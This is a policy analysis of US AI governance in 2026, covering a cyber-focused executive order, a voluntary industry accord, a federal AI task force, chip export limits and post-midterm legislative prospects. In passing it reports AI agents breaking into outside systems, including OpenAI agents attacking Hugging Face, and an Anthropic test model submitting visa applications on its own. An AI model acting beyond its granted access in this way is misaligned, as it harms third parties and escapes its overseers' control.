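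Developers can decline at any stage. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence, permit or advance clearance for new models. If government testers found that a model could black out a city, they could ask the company to wait, but the order would not let them require it. They would need another power, or informal pressure of the kind that has led several AI executives to believe that officials now expect early access.

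The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could automate AI research would not qualify, even though it would matter much more in a race to AGI.

Most of the order is about defending computers. Federal agencies must strengthen their own networks, and the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where government and industry work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities could get help from covered models. The order also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Those prosecutions may do little about accidents like the Hugging Face breach, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intent.

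### The White House accord

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, and some industry leaders were asking for regulation. Trump instead invited the companies to lunch, and on 29 September leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes a one-page document that commits them to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

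These promises could do some good. An outside auditor might notice that a test environment was not properly isolated, and directors who have to review a risk will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know about it. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump himself calls it "morally binding". Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, resigned as the company's chief executive on 12 November, and it is unclear whether the moral obligation passes to his successor. Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centres run many of the leading models, were not among the six signatories.

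The government might be able to enforce a little of it indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it could pursue a developer that advertised an audit it had never commissioned. A company that openly dropped its audits would probably be safe.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI, though it doesn't build anything itself. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. All four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

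The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The charter began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period would end on 12 February 2027, or on 1 February if counted from Trump's announcement. The Force had apparently published no early findings by late November.

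The US task force's report will assess the risks of AI and how much responsibility the federal government should take for them, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. At its October meeting, the task force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on threats to computer networks and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability", which is the topic most relevant to AGI. The advisers are presumably the council that David Sacks co-chairs. He opposed Amodei's proposals because of what they would cost start-ups, so the advisers seem unlikely to recommend compulsory licensing. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

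The Force has been much firmer about accidents. In the week of the meeting, its leaders warned AI companies that reporting accidents late, correcting them inadequately and failing to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (where users get round a model's safeguards).

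A company that ignored the warning would not be breaking any of the Force's rules. A president can't give a task force power over private companies just by announcing it, and neither the announcement nor accounts of the first meeting mention a budget. But its leaders have power through their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can demand documents and sue, and Michael can influence what the Pentagon buys. Michael also wrote the memorandum behind Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, so a chief executive would probably answer a stern letter from him even if the Force's charter gave him no power to require a reply.

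That gives officials real but unpredictable control. The companies have no definition of an incident, no deadline for reporting one and no fixed penalty, so they have to guess what will annoy the officials. They may also hesitate to report a serious failure to an official who could respond by cutting off their military sales. Aviation regulators address this by protecting pilots who promptly report their own mistakes, and Michael's system might need something similar.

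The Justice Department's own task force has clearer powers. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommending priorities and serving as the department's contact with the Force. It can take people to court under existing law. But under its founding memorandum, it also advises on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation" and, on request, receives notice before prosecutors bring charges. That notice could prevent contradictory cases, or let political appointees stop an awkward one.

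### Selling American AI and withholding chips

On 15 November, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would name more than two dozen American companies as AI "national champions". According to The Next Web's *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be named AI national champions, WSJ reports* (2026), the plan aims to persuade foreign governments and companies to buy American AI instead of Chinese. That is less ambitious than the phrase usually implies, since a national champion is normally a company that a government protects or subsidises so that it can lead an industry. The list would reportedly include Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so one part of the government would be recommending Anthropic to foreign buyers while another still treated it as a danger to military supplies.

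The plan builds on a programme that the Commerce Department already runs. In April the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer complete packages, from chips to applications. The department had received 78 applications by July and approved 33 of them on 16 November. The Next Web's *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) lists the groups' benefits: help from American diplomats, faster reviews of export licences and priority referrals for federal finance. From 30 November, companies could also apply for support for a single deal without offering a complete package.

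The champions list had not appeared by 19 November, and it may overlap a good deal with the 33 groups. None of this support requires a company to train a particular model or hand over its weights. Backing more than two dozen companies also leaves them competing with one another, whereas a state-led AGI project would probably merge them or choose one. Schmidt supports this kind of competition with China.

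Three days after choosing the export groups, Commerce introduced a rule that comes much closer to a race. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports of advanced American chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department thinks the risk of diversion is high, with an exception for American companies that file reports. The stated aim is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models.

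This is the most enforceable of the year's measures, because wilful breaches of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. It also fits the part of Barnett and Scher's US National Project that aims to hold other nations back. The Trump administration has only tentatively begun to control domestic developers, mostly through defence contracts, and has left it to the companies to attempt to build superintelligence.

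### The case for leading without regulating

The administration says openly that it is in a race. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a contest for "global dominance" in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. On this view, a country wins by having more customers, chips and useful products than its rivals, whether or not it reaches AGI first, and regulation could slow it down.

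Clayton makes a more direct argument about safety. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks relayed by Formosa Deportiva's *President Donald Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force AI task force*. He thinks falling behind would increase both identified and unidentified dangers, especially from America's adversaries, and that a leader is better placed to deal with them.

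He is largely right about cyberattacks. If American companies are first to have a model that finds hidden software flaws, American banks can fix their systems before criminals or Chinese spies have anything as good, which is the purpose of the June order. The argument is weaker for loss of control. The first country to build a more capable model is also the first to find out how it fails, and OpenAI was at the frontier when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A lead can help only if the developer is willing to use the extra time to be careful.

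Critics can also cite Trump, who told the executives on 29 September, "We have a very big lead." If he is right, the United States has time to wait a few months while someone checks a dangerous model. If the lead is about six months, as Schmidt believes, the administration has a better reason to worry about delay, but it can't also reassure people that America is comfortably ahead.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called prominent AI leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist and wanted the industry to police itself and come up with solutions, according to The Business Times. Self-policing has some merit, since the people who train a model understand it best and detailed rules soon go out of date. But a company that polices itself more strictly than its competitors may lose business to them, which is partly why Amodei wants the same obligations to apply to everyone.

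Clayton expects the Force to develop safeguards in discussion with the industry. He cites finance, where companies worked out risk models with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he used to chair. But those regulators have legal powers, so a bank that disagrees with the Federal Reserve about its risks still has to hold the capital that the rules require. In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary scheme, closer to the White House accord, for supervising the largest investment banks. In September 2008, after Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had collapsed, the SEC's chairman at the time ended the scheme and said that voluntary regulation "does not work".

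### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and take control in January 2027. They will then be able to subpoena witnesses and documents, so when Clayton's report arrives, his critics can question him about it under oath. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects them to examine chip exports, the Pentagon's use of AI in war planning, its relationships with frontier developers, and how those developers test their models.

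Democratic committee leaders in the House have already started asking for more than the Force does. They asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, as National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports. The deadline is definite, but it runs from detection. OpenAI took until 20 July to trace the Hugging Face breach to its own agents, so on a strict reading it could have waited until 22 July to tell anyone. A law would also have to require companies to look for incidents.

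Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate committee responsible for much of this, wants enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. Another Democratic draft would make developers liable when their AI does something that would be unlawful for a person to do. Other proposals go as far as a federal charter for AI companies, like the ones banks need. All of these proposals would control developers rather than have the government build AGI.

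Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks the result makes strong AI legislation much more likely. But Trump can still veto it, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, and Democrats are a long way from being able to override him. An early count by WilmerHale gave them 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would need these extra votes:

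| | Democratic seats | To end a filibuster | To override a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 256 | Not needed | 34 more (290 in all) |
| Senate | 55 | 5 more (60 in all) | 12 more (67 in all) |

Democrats also disagree about whether they want licences, charters, liability or taxes. Their best chance is probably to attach a few requirements to a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill. Incident reporting seems a good candidate, since the Force has already told the companies it wants reports.

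Voters may have affected the pace of AI more directly. More than 30 local and state ballot measures restricting data centres passed on the same day, and Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American capacity. Such bans would give companies a strong reason to build on federal land, where the government could set its own conditions for the lease.
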